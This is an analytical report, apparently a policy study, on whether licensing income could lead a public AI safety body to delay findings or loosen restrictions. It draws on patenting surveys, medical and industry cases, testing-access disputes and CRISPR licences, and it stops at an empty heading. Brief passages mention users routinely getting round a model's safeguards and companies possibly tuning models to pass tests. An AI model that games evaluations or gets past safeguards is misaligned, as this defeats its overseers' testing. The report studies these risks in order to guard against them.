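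Economists who study academic patenting have mostly reached a more optimistic conclusion. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2006) covers the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists between 1968 and 1999. Simply comparing patenters with non-patenters would have been misleading, because productive scientists are more likely to patent and tend to do so just after a good year. The economists therefore estimated each scientist's chance of patenting from earlier publications, field and employer, and gave more weight to scientists whose choice was unlikely given that record, such as a patenter who had looked like a typical non-patenter.

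After this adjustment, scientists who had begun to patent published about 27 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have. Comparing each scientist with their own earlier record gave an estimated increase of 22 per cent. The patenting scientists' papers appeared in journals at least as good as before. In the 2009 published version, Azoulay and colleagues again found more papers and a weak improvement in quality. They concluded that the common fear about patenting is misplaced, at least in its simplest form.

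They tested the fear that patenting takes time away from science or reduces the incentive to publish. Their evidence against it is good, although, as they acknowledge, their method can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. But we can learn very little from it about whether researchers withhold unwelcome results, as a rough calculation shows. Researchers in the Walsh survey published about seven papers each in two years, or ten or eleven in three. Eighteen of them would therefore produce about 190 papers in three years. If one of them permanently withheld one unwelcome result, the group's output would fall by about half of one per cent, which an increase of more than 20 per cent would completely hide.

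Journal quality wouldn't reveal a withheld report either. A report that a laboratory's own test fails in half of all cases might have gone to a modest journal, so leaving it out could raise the laboratory's average journal ranking. *What, Me Worry?*, a 2021 review of research on ties between universities and industry, notes that policy scholars mostly judge these ties by the number of papers and the ranking of the journals. A safety institute could publish more every year and still withhold the only report its licensee feared. To notice the omission, somebody would need a list of what the institute had tested.

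#### A drift towards commercial subjects

The same economists did find that patenting changed what scientists worked on. Once a scientist began to patent, the share of papers written with a company researcher rose by 29 per cent. A score for how patentable the research was, based on words in the papers' titles, rose by about 9 per cent. The economists declined to call this harmful, because commercially useful biology can also be scientifically important.

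The drift would matter more at a safety body. Suppose a team with a successful licence for monitoring software spends its time improving the software and never investigates whether a new kind of agent can evade it. Nobody has done anything improper, and there is no finding to suppress, so a survey about delayed papers would miss this too.

Researchers disagree about how often commercial prospects steer research. When Walsh and colleagues asked scientists why they had chosen a recent project, only about 8 per cent rated its commercial potential as more than moderately important, while 97 per cent rated its scientific importance that highly. Among researchers working on drugs and other therapies, about 20 per cent gave commercial potential that rating. The small shift that Azoulay and his colleagues found is compatible with both sets of answers, because they studied what scientists did, and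 people are not always good judges of their own motives.

#### Access to patented research

The other reassuring result is that patents rarely stop scientists from using each other's discoveries. Only about 1 per cent of the academics in the Walsh survey had delayed a project because of somebody else's patent, and none had abandoned one. Most never checked whether a patent existed. Owners seldom sued academics, because a lawsuit would cost a lot and recover little, and they might later need those colleagues' goodwill.

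Researchers had more trouble getting physical materials and unpublished data than using patented inventions. Colleagues did not meet 19 per cent of recent requests for materials. Cohen and Walsh explain the difference by how difficult and expensive it is to keep people out. A patent owner has to discover the infringement and then go to court, whereas the owner of a cell line can ignore an email. An unwelcome finding is even easier to withhold, because outsiders don't know it exists. Low rates of trouble with patents therefore can't be used to estimate how often people hide results.

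The survey also gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. Scientists who had refused a request mostly cited the effort involved or the need to protect their own future papers, and few mentioned money. Yet Walsh, Cho and Cohen found that researchers with a history of commercial activity refused more requests, even after allowing for competition and workload. Either these scientists did not recognise the influence or they preferred to give a more respectable reason. Scientists are probably also reluctant to admit delaying "undesired results", which would make every figure for such delays too low.

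Some of the apparent effect of commercial interests may be due to competition between scientists. Fields with valuable inventions also tend to be crowded, and scientists hid work from competitors long before universities had licensing offices. The National Academies describe separating the two influences as one of the difficulties in this research, and both mattered in the Walsh data.

### Cases in which the university had a stake

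Surveys say little about what managers do when a warning threatens something the institution owns. Case histories can show this in detail.

#### The Gelsinger trial

Ownership is clearest in the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trial, in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. James Wilson, who led the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had founded Genovo in 1992 and held up to 30 per cent of it. The university held a much smaller stake. Genovo provided about a fifth of the institute's roughly $25 million annual budget in return for exclusive rights to commercialise its discoveries. When Targeted Genetics bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million.

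These sums put very different pressure on the university, the institute and Wilson, who ran the institute. A university with a budget in the billions would hardly notice $1.4 million. The institute would have noticed losing a fifth of its income, and Wilson also had a personal fortune at stake. Anyone who looked only at the university's accounts would have judged the conflict trivial.

One failure in the trial was that negative safety findings did not reach the people who needed them. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that the team should have reported promptly to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before treating anyone else. The consent form that volunteers signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related treatment. Ross McKinney writes in *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* (McKinney and Korn, 2005) that neither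 the investigator nor the institution pursued many clues that something was wrong.

The lawyer Alan Milstein argued that their investment had blinded them both. No court decided whether he was right, because the university settled with the family. It later paid about $517,000 to settle the federal government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson has denied that money influenced him.

Poor reporting also appears to have extended well beyond Pennsylvania. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH reviewed gene therapy trials that used the same type of virus and counted 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them to the NIH promptly, as its rules required. Many of those other teams had company ties too, so these figures don't rule out commercial influence. But Pennsylvania's failure to report was normal for the field, and its shares in Genovo may not have made its reporting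 any worse.

#### Duke's cancer tests

McKinney, who worked at Duke University's medical school, argued in 2005 that universities could test their own inventions if outsiders supervised the work. A difficult case at Duke began in 2006, when two of its cancer researchers, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, announced that patterns of gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy would work. Duke sought patents on the method, and a company called CancerGuide Diagnostics planned to sell tests based on the research. It is unclear how much Duke itself stood to earn, so the case is weaker evidence about licensing income than the one at Pennsylvania.

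Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results and found elementary mistakes. In one data set the gene names were off by one row. In others, somebody had swapped the labels for tumours that responded to a drug and tumours that resisted it. A test based on swapped labels could lead doctors to choose the treatment least likely to help a patient. The statisticians began raising these problems with the researchers in 2006 and published some of them in 2007. Duke nevertheless started three trials that used the predictions to choose patients' treatment.

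In 2008, Bradford Perez, a medical student in the laboratory, wrote a memo explaining why he thought the methods were unreliable. Duke did not open an investigation, and he left the laboratory. In 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published a fuller critique, the university paused the trials and asked two outside statisticians for a review. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke new evidence of errors, but the university did not pass it on to the reviewers. They endorsed the approach, and the trials resumed in early 2010.

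Duke stopped the trials permanently that autumn, about four years after the first warnings. The decision followed a report in a newsletter, The Cancer Letter, that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes scholar. Federal investigators concluded in 2015 that he had falsified data.

This case is closer than the surveys to what a safety body's director would face. Duke officials received specific criticism of a product the university hoped to sell, and they controlled what the reviewers saw. But Duke also had research grants, papers in famous journals and its reputation to protect, and patients were already in the trials. It might therefore have acted the same way without any patents.

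Universities have mishandled warnings even when they had nothing to sell. Haarmann and colleagues describe how Robert Sprague told the National Institute of Mental Health in the 1980s that he suspected a collaborator, Stephen Breuning, of falsifying research. The University of Pittsburgh, where Breuning then worked, held a few meetings and found no serious fault, but it had not examined the research he did there. Three years later the institute found Breuning guilty of serious misconduct, and Sprague lost a grant he had held for 17 years. Pittsburgh was protecting its reputation, and a tax-funded safety body would also have a reputation to protect.

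#### Synthroid

The University of California, San Francisco, had no patent, royalty or shares at stake when a company blocked one of its studies. The manufacturer of Synthroid, a widely used thyroid drug, had paid the pharmacist Betty Dong to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well. The company, by then Boots Pharmaceuticals, attacked the study's methods for years. In 1995, when a leading medical journal was about to print the study, Boots blocked publication by invoking a clause in the research contract that required its written consent to publish.

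The researchers withdrew the paper after the university's lawyers told them they would have to defend themselves in court without its help. The paper appeared in 1997, about seven years after they had finished the work. Synthroid brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so each year of delay was worth far more to Boots than the study had cost.

The delay was longer than the one at Duke, even though the university gained nothing from the drug's sales. A contract clause and fear of litigation were enough to cause it. To judge whether it can publish, an institute should therefore read its research contracts and access agreements as closely as its licences. A body that shares in a product's revenue may also stay quiet without outside pressure, unlike Dong, who wanted to publish and could identify an opponent.

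### How large an effect the evidence supports

These surveys do not measure how often scientists with an unwelcome finding hold it back, which is what a safety body needs to know. The follow-up figures of 5 and 1 per cent are shares of all the scientists in each group, but most of them may never have had a result that anybody wished to hide. The table shows how often the survey would imply that such findings are held back, for different shares of scientists with one, assuming no more than one each.

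| Scientists who had an unwelcome finding | Industry-funded scientists who delayed it | Other scientists who delayed it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The share of scientists with an unwelcome finding may also differ between the groups, since those with industry money more often test products that a company hopes to sell. If half of them had such a finding and only a tenth of the others did, the rate of delay among scientists with unwelcome findings would be 10 per cent in both groups. The whole fivefold gap would then come from what the scientists studied, and money would have had no effect on their honesty.

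Estimates based on self-reports are probably too low, for the reason the Walsh survey suggests. The cases push estimates up, because writers choose ones that went wrong. A university that publishes a damaging result about its own patent, loses the licence and carries on does not become a famous case. We cannot work out from the Pennsylvania and Duke cases how often a financial stake leads to silence, because nobody has counted the times universities with a stake published anyway.

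The review by Haarmann and colleagues adds little because it found few publications that went beyond case presentations. Half of its 48 publications discussed income from intellectual property or shares, but the reviewers did not separate demonstrated consequences from those merely discussed. They excluded pure laboratory research, and 42 of the publications concerned North America. In their discussion, they mention more useful evidence from a comparison of articles on breast cancer screening. Authors who worked in screening were less likely than others to acknowledge that it leads to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment. This is an actual difference in published conclusions, though it involves the authors' jobs and beliefs as well as their employers' income.

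University rates may not apply to a body that depends more heavily on licences. Parks and Disis (2004), in *Conflicts of interest in translational research*, observed that technology transfer usually brings a university only a tiny fraction of what it receives for sponsored research, including government grants. Most university managers can therefore afford to lose a licence, but the director in the earlier worked example could not do so comfortably. But a safety body exists to find faults, and its staff may be prouder of a damaging report than a university inventor would be. There are no data on the net effect of these two differences.

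Commercial involvement was associated with about three times the odds of long delays in the 1997 survey, and with five times the rate for undesired results in the later one. The absolute numbers were low, in the range of 1 to 6 per cent of scientists over three years. The surveys do not establish how much royalties affect an institution's decision to publish. They are consistent with an effect close to zero, but also with one in which a quarter of unwelcome findings about licensed products were published late.

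In an institute with 100 researchers, a rate of 1 per cent would mean one person holding back a result over three years, and a rate of 5 per cent would mean five. Someone designing a safeguard can use that range to judge whether it is worthwhile, but even the lower rate is not reassuring, because the harm depends mostly on which result is held back. One late report on a monitoring tool that thousands of companies use could do more harm than all the other delays.

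## Judging the risk to publication: evidence from public-private partnerships

Partnerships between public bodies and companies usually have written terms on who chooses the research and who may delay publishing the results. Outsiders can compare those terms with what happened, which was not possible with the surveys of university scientists.

Three American partnerships make a useful comparison. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers. In 1998 the Swiss company Novartis agreed to fund most of the professors in one department at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a trial of moderate drinking that drinks companies were helping to pay for. Only the Berkeley agreement dealt with licences.

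| | Health Effects Institute | Novartis and Berkeley | Alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | An independent committee, after sponsors commented on a five-year plan | Three professors and two company representatives | Officials and outside scientists, after talks with the industry |
| Who saw results first | HEI's reviewers | The company, about a month ahead | The researchers |
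| Who could delay publication | No sponsor | The company, for about four months in all | No donor |
| Who owned inventions | Rarely an issue | The university, but the company could negotiate first for about a third | Not an issue |

### The Health Effects Institute

Changes to American law in 1977 required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The industry and the EPA distrusted each other and produced "dueling, defensive science", according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). In 1980 the two sides founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce studies that both could believe. Dan Greenbaum was HEI's president in 2022.

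The EPA and the motor industry normally pay equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's core budget. The EPA's half was $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In 1986, 24 manufacturers shared the industry's half. If they had paid equally, each would have provided about 2 per cent of the core budget, compared with 9 per cent from the cloud company in the worked example. Big manufacturers probably paid more, but no single one could do much damage by leaving.

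Sponsors comment on HEI's research plan every five years and must approve its board members, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. One committee selects research teams by competition, and a separate committee reviews their work. The teams are free to publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed. HEI publishes the report with its reviewers' commentary, whatever the result. Unlike a right to publish, the duty to report also covers scientists who would rather keep quiet.

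Some of the resulting publications cost the vehicle industry money. In 1993 a Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles in the air to early death, and the EPA relied on it for a strict new limit in 1997. Industry groups demanded the underlying data. HEI commissioned an independent team, which reanalysed all of it and reported nearly the same result in 2000, removing one of the main objections to the limit. Three later HEI studies, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, linked air pollution to early death even at levels below the legal limits of the time. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national tailpipe rules have probably reduced adverse birth outcomes.

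HEI also publishes results that suit the industry. In one experiment nearly 90 older adults breathed ozone for a few hours, and the researchers found no clear harm to their hearts. One would expect honest research to produce a mixed record, though a body trying to please both of its funders might produce one too.

Most of this account of HEI's safeguards comes from its own president. In *Air Quality Standards* (1986), government auditors at GAO judged HEI's research to be of high quality and saw no reason to stop the funding. But HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects by then, and the auditors' evidence of its credibility came from officials at the EPA and in industry, its two funders. The studies HEI has published since are better evidence of its credibility.

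Vehicle makers have reasons to keep paying even when they dislike a result. The law required them to do such research anyway, and a favourable study is worth much more if the EPA believes it. A company that licenses a monitoring tool from a safety body has no similar reason to keep paying after the body reports that the tool fails.

### Novartis and Berkeley

Novartis's agricultural research arm promised Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years, roughly a third of the department's research budget. In return, the company could negotiate first for licences on about a third of the department's discoveries, including some that were publicly funded. The agreement did not entitle it to a licence on any particular terms.

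More than half of the professors polled across the department's college said the agreement would harm academic freedom. Berkeley's academic senate asked for an external review, which Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, completed with colleagues in 2004. They found that neither the fears nor the hopes had come true. They saw little sign that the company had steered the research, and it had made little use of its right to negotiate first. The reviewers still advised Berkeley to avoid deals that cover a whole department. By then, Novartis had merged its agricultural business into a new company, Syngenta, which let the agreement lapse in 2003.

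The most serious complaint involved Ignacio Chapela, a biologist in the same college but outside the funded department, who had criticised the agreement publicly. In 2003 the university refused him tenure, although his colleagues had voted heavily in his favour. Busch's team did not decide whether the refusal was justified, but concluded that the agreement had played a part in it, because some of the officials involved had conflicts of interest. The refusal may also have had other causes, since scientists disputed Chapela's best-known paper, on genetically modified maize in Mexico. Berkeley gave him tenure in 2005. A count of delayed papers in the funded department would not have included this case.

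The four-month limit on delay was fairly ordinary. Most research universities in the United States and Canada allow sponsors a limited delay, usually under six months, to file patents and remove company secrets, as Kneller and colleagues found. Canada's association of university teachers wants a limit of 60 days. Other countries give companies more power:

- Britain's Lambert agreements, a set of model contracts, let a sponsor control publication if it pays the full cost of the project.
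- Japanese companies can censor academic papers from joint research.
- Korean researchers and companies apparently agree that a sponsor should be able to require deletions.

These were the norms for universities more than ten years ago. If they persist, a safety institute in Seoul that adopted the usual local contract could have much weaker rights than the Berkeley professors had.

The Berkeley agreement is the closest of the three to licensing income, since Novartis was paying for a chance to license. But it was a mild test of the risk to publication. Novartis paid a fixed sum in advance, so professors put no royalties at risk by publishing unwelcome results, and the department's job was to study plants rather than look for faults in Novartis's products.

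### The alcohol trial

The NIH's alcohol institute planned to assign about 7,800 people at high risk of heart disease to have either one drink a day or none, and to follow them for about six years. Drinks companies pledged almost $68 million of the trial's roughly $100 million cost through a foundation that collects private donations for the NIH. The companies were to have no say in the trial's design, conduct or analysis.

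In March 2018 the New York Times reported that officials and scientists had courted the alcohol industry years earlier and suggested that the trial could show that moderate drinking is healthy. NIH rules forbid staff to solicit donations. An advisory group found that some officials had hidden these contacts from colleagues. The early talks also seemed to have given the scientist who later led the trial an advantage over possible competitors. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, ended the trial in June, after it had enrolled 105 people.

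The advisers also criticised the trial's design. It was large and long enough to detect a fall in heart attacks, but probably not a rise in cancer. The researchers could therefore have published everything they found and still given a misleading picture.

Publication clauses cannot help when a safety body never tests its licensed tool against new agents. Anyone judging a safety body should read its test plans as well as its reports, and ask which failures each test could have detected.

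The alcohol institute would not have earned any money from drink sales, so the case is not direct evidence about royalties. Money was also not the only possible motive. Earlier research had suggested that moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks, and some of the people involved may have sincerely expected the trial to confirm this.

### Access dependence at the AI Security Institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

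A company that dislikes a report can retaliate without openly refusing the next test. It can send the model a week later, allow fewer queries, or leave the institute's technical questions unanswered. The institute would find it hard to prove that any of these was a punishment, and its staff may start to word reports cautiously even if nobody has threatened them.

Suppose the institute tests 12 models a year before release, four of them from one company. If a harsh report had a 10 per cent chance of ending that company's cooperation for a year, the expected loss would be 0.4 tests. Few directors would bury a serious finding to avoid that loss. But a director might tone down a paragraph, and could defend this as protecting the public, because next year's tests may catch something worse. Softening a report to save a royalty would be much harder to justify, so dependence on access is probably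 harder to notice in oneself than a financial interest.

Some evidence suggests that the institute's early negotiators thought along these lines. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the British government first asked companies for the weights of their models, then dropped the request when they resisted. Officials believed it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to press the request and risk losing access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," said Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, adding that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". These accounts concern what the institute asked for and do not establish that it changed a report.

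The institute has published some criticism. In 2024 it and its American counterpart reported that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards in a version of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic continued to share models. The institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 was also blunt about the state of safety methods. Companies benefit from cooperating because the institute finds dozens of weaknesses for them at public expense.

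#### September 2026

The institute's access also depended on the American government. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the government wanted to be sure that American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The companies had launched three more models on 22 September, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted that launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

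The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news without comment from the companies or President Trump. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

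None of the reports suggests that the White House or the companies were punishing the institute for criticism. The episode may even weaken the argument for tact, since more tactful reports from the institute could not have preserved its access. But a body that has just seen how easily it can lose access may be more careful with the companies that still provide it.

#### What the agreements say about publishing

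The institute's model-testing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may see a report in advance, ask for deletions or delay its publication. The government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent with no legal force. Google DeepMind's partnership with the institute mentions joint publications on safety research, but this does not give the institute a right to publish a bad test result against the company's wishes.

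TIME reported in early 2025 that the institute often does not disclose its results or whether the company acted on them. The institute cites security and intellectual property. Both can be good reasons, since a published finding could, for example, show people how to make a model help with a biological weapon. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute is withholding a finding for security or to stay on good terms with a company.

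The known terms protect the institute's tests. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers, so that they could not adjust a model to pass them. The institute would also need terms like HEI's, which protect the publication of results.

### FrontierMath

A company can also pay an organisation to keep the company's funding secret. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research non-profit, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Dozens of mathematicians had written the problems, and Epoch kept most of them secret so that AI companies could not train models on the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for the best earlier models.

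At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work. It later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back to check results independently. Several contributors said they had not known. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and acknowledged that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors from the start.

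As a result, mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI, and readers could not take its role into account when they first judged the benchmark. If a safety body signed a similar clause with a licensee, the first step of the tracing procedure would fail because the payer would be missing from the list.

The concealment does not show that the score was false. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, which is weak protection but not evidence of cheating. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. However, the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used much more computing power, and the problem set had changed.

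A better check is to compare a model's results on problems OpenAI had seen with its results on those Epoch held back. Epoch did this in early 2026 for a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on the hardest group of problems. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 held back. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the model would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. This cannot settle what happened with o3, but a safety body could use the same method to reassure people about a benchmark that a company has paid for.

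A body that sells something to AI developers may favour its customers, even without secrecy or bad faith. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated two firms that each sold training data and ranked models. A different language model stood in for each firm's staff. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. The two language models then judged both copies on about 800 new questions. Each judge preferred the copy trained on its own answers about 12 percentage points more often than the other judge did.

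No money was involved, so the gap came entirely from shared habits of writing. Human experts might behave differently, but the experiment suggests that any safety body that licenses data to developers and then tests their models could be biased towards them, even if its staff never saw the accounts.

### Which terms would still work under a licence

HEI's duty to publish is the term most worth copying because it applies even when no company has asked for anything. When a safety body earns royalties, the pressure not to publish may come from its own managers. But HEI pays outside teams and can insist on their reports. A safety body that tests its own licensed tool would have to enforce the duty on itself, unless an outsider had a list of the tests.

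Balanced funding is much harder to transfer to an institution that relies on licensing income. The EPA and the vehicle makers often want different answers, so a report that annoys one may please the other. But a licensee and the institution that collects its royalties both want the product to sell. Although signing up more licensees would make the institution less dependent on each one, a finding that the tool does not work would hurt all the licensees.

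A time limit on delaying publication only partly helps. For the institute in the worked example, a four-month delay like the one Novartis could request would preserve £2.8 million in royalties, so a shorter limit would be better. The limit should also bind the institute's managers, who may want a delay as much as the company does. Keeping the company out of designing tests is also sensible but insufficient, because the institute itself has a stake in the result.

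Public AI safety institutions could easily adopt public disclosure of every payer, at little cost. Disclosure would not have prevented the alcohol trial's problems, because people knew that the industry was contributing but not how the officials had obtained the money. An institution should therefore also publish any contact it had with a company before signing a contract.

This evidence supports only modest confidence. HEI's good record may owe as much to the law behind it as to its rules, and no similar partnership without those rules exists for comparison. None of these bodies had to decide whether to publish a finding that would cut its own royalties. Berkeley might have faced that choice if Novartis and its successor had made more use of their licensing rights.

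## Judging the risk to restrictions on dangerous capabilities

Restricting a dangerous capability is a separate decision from publishing a finding, and it usually costs more. In the worked example, the institute had an even chance of losing nothing if it published the fault in its monitoring tool, but withdrawing the tool would certainly have cost it £25.2 million over three years. The loss lasts as long as the restriction, so the institute has a reason to reconsider the restriction every time it draws up a budget.

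An institute earns nothing from the people its restrictions protect. If it refuses to sell a tool that finds software flaws, it may protect hospitals and power companies from attack, but they will probably never hear of the refusal. Publishing a damaging report earns an institute some respect, but it may have to keep a refusal quiet because explaining it could show others what to build. An institute could therefore publish every bad result promptly and still sell tools it should have withheld.

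### The forms a restriction can take

| Restriction | Income the institute gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not building the capability | None yet, because nobody is paying for it | Somebody else may build it |
| Building it but not releasing it | All sales | Others may steal or copy it |
| Refusing a particular licensee | One contract | The company may buy a substitute |
| Forbidding certain uses | Part of the price | Somebody has to notice violations |
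| Staged access, starting with a few trusted users | Some sales, for a time | Pressure to move to the next stage |

Restraint is easiest before a project starts, when there is no licensee to lose and no inventor expecting royalties. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, made a similar argument about biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. They thought it impractical to stop scientists from publishing results and preferred to make a review a condition of government funding. Such a requirement need not be a heavy burden. Of more than 50,000 projects funded by the NIH, fewer than 800 involved the germs and toxins that American policy covered, and reviewers classed only ten as research of concern.

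Their article is an opinion piece about grants. An institute that gets part of its income from licences may find early restraint harder, because it may choose projects for what they could earn.

### Why owning an invention might help

The case against licensing income is that a licence forbidding some uses is worth less to the buyer, who will expect a discount. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that an institution with a lot of money at stake in its patents may not want to weaken the market for them.

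They nevertheless favour such licences. A patent owner can forbid a use immediately, while a legislature may need years to agree on a law. The owner often invented the technology and may foresee its dangers before anyone else. It can also write narrower terms than a law would, and ask a court to enforce them. A safety body that gives its tools away has none of these powers, so licensing more of them could give it more control over their use.

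This is a good argument for owning inventions, but a weaker one for earning money from them. An institute could patent a dangerous method and license it free of charge, on strict conditions, to a few hospitals or security teams. It would still have the same legal right to refuse everyone else, and it would lose no royalties by refusing. Licensing income would help mainly by paying for lawyers and inspections, which a government could fund directly.

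### The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences

The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, provides the best-known test. It holds important patents on CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. In September 2016 it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture, but prohibited three applications. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gave the institute's reasons as its chief business officer:

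- Gene drives, which spread a new gene through a whole wild species, could disrupt ecosystems.
- Sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year.
- Modified tobacco could increase smoking. The ban leaves room for basic research and for growing useful proteins in tobacco plants.

These are real licences from a research body with a public mission, so they bear more directly on the question than most of the evidence on publication. However, the Broad is funded mainly by grants and donations, and the bans probably cost it little. Rozen noted that nobody had sold sterile seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old, and IFLScience reported that Monsanto had already vowed not to. A gene drive spreads by itself, so it is a poor product for a company that wants to sell seed every year. The tobacco ban may have cost more, but it is unclear whether any tobacco company had wanted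 a licence.

An earlier licence may have meant giving up more income. In 2014 the Broad gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use its CRISPR patents to treat human disease. Guerrini and colleagues report that Editas agreed not to edit human embryos or reproductive cells, and not to modify animals to grow organs for human patients. Many countries already banned editing embryos for pregnancy, but animal organs could become a large market, and surgeons had put gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients by 2024. However, a patent owner can exclude a use from one licence in order to sell it to someone else, so this clause does not prove that the Broad gave up the income.

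A written ban on a use does not show how much income an institution gives up by imposing it. Suppose the institute in the worked example forbids its cloud company to sell the monitoring tool to customers who provide 2 per cent of its sales. The institute would lose £168,000 a year, or £3.4 million if those customers provided 40 per cent. Willingness to accept the smaller loss is poor evidence that it would accept one twenty times as large. The most valuable deal a body has refused is therefore better evidence of its restraint than a list of forbidden uses.

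The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* ties its bans to "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus". That is sensible for a research centre with no mandate to decide such questions alone. A public AI safety body would often have to act sooner, while only its own testers knew about the danger.

#### Who enforces the terms

The patent owner has to enforce license restrictions. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) explains that an owner must usually discover a violation and go to court, and that a patent is valid only in the country that granted it. A body that depends on royalties would have to investigate its own customer, pay lawyers to sue it and perhaps end the contract that funds its staff, all of which it could avoid by not looking very hard for violations.

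A company can also look for another supplier. The University of California and the Broad both claim the basic CRISPR invention. The university had largely won the dispute in Europe by 2021, but an American patent board ruled for the Broad and its partners in March 2026. Wilson Sonsini warns in *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026) that settling ownership could take several more years. Until then, a ban by one claimant gives only uncertain protection.

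Patent owners have even less control over their own government's use of an invention. The US government may use inventions made with federal money for free, and any other patented invention if it pays compensation. An American safety body therefore could not rely on a patent to keep a capability away from the US armed forces.

Patents generally last 20 years from the application date, so the Broad's earliest CRISPR patents should expire in the early 2030s. After that, anyone may use the method, including for gene drives, unless a law forbids it. Guerrini and colleagues see the time limit as an advantage because it gives lawmakers years to decide. A restriction may also end before the patent does. Scheinerman and Sherkow warn that private owners could quickly reverse their own bans. In AI, competitors may build something equivalent long before a patent expires, which will probably limit the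 patent's usefulness more often than expiry will.

### Patenting gene drives to control them

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tried to use a patent for control rather than income. He helped invent CRISPR gene drives and was a co-inventor on Harvard's patent application. In 2016 he proposed barring laboratories from gene drive work unless they disclosed their plans before any experiment and followed agreed safety procedures.

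In MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016), Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, thought this could work, but said Esvelt "might have to sue people" to make them comply. The article also reports that Esvelt had been alarmed when, a few months after he filed his patent, a California laboratory independently arrived at the same idea and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. A patent could not have stopped these scientists, because they did not know they needed permission.

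The proposal did not make openness normal. Esvelt wrote in a Healio article (2018) that advance registration was still rare in gene drive research because nobody had changed scientists' incentives. The difficulty was that enforcement would have meant suing other academics, which patent owners seldom do. Greed does not explain the result, since Esvelt wanted openness and not royalties. Esvelt argued in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* that only non-profits should develop such technologies for the foreseeable future.

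An owner can also use a patent to prevent scrutiny. Myriad Genetics held American patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer and told other laboratories to stop testing for mutations in them. According to *Patents over ‘technologies’*, Myriad became the only American provider, so it could charge high prices and patients could not get a second opinion. The US Supreme Court ended this monopoly in 2013. A safety institute with a patented testing method could similarly stop outsiders from checking its results, and might call this a safety measure.

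### Use-restricted AI licences

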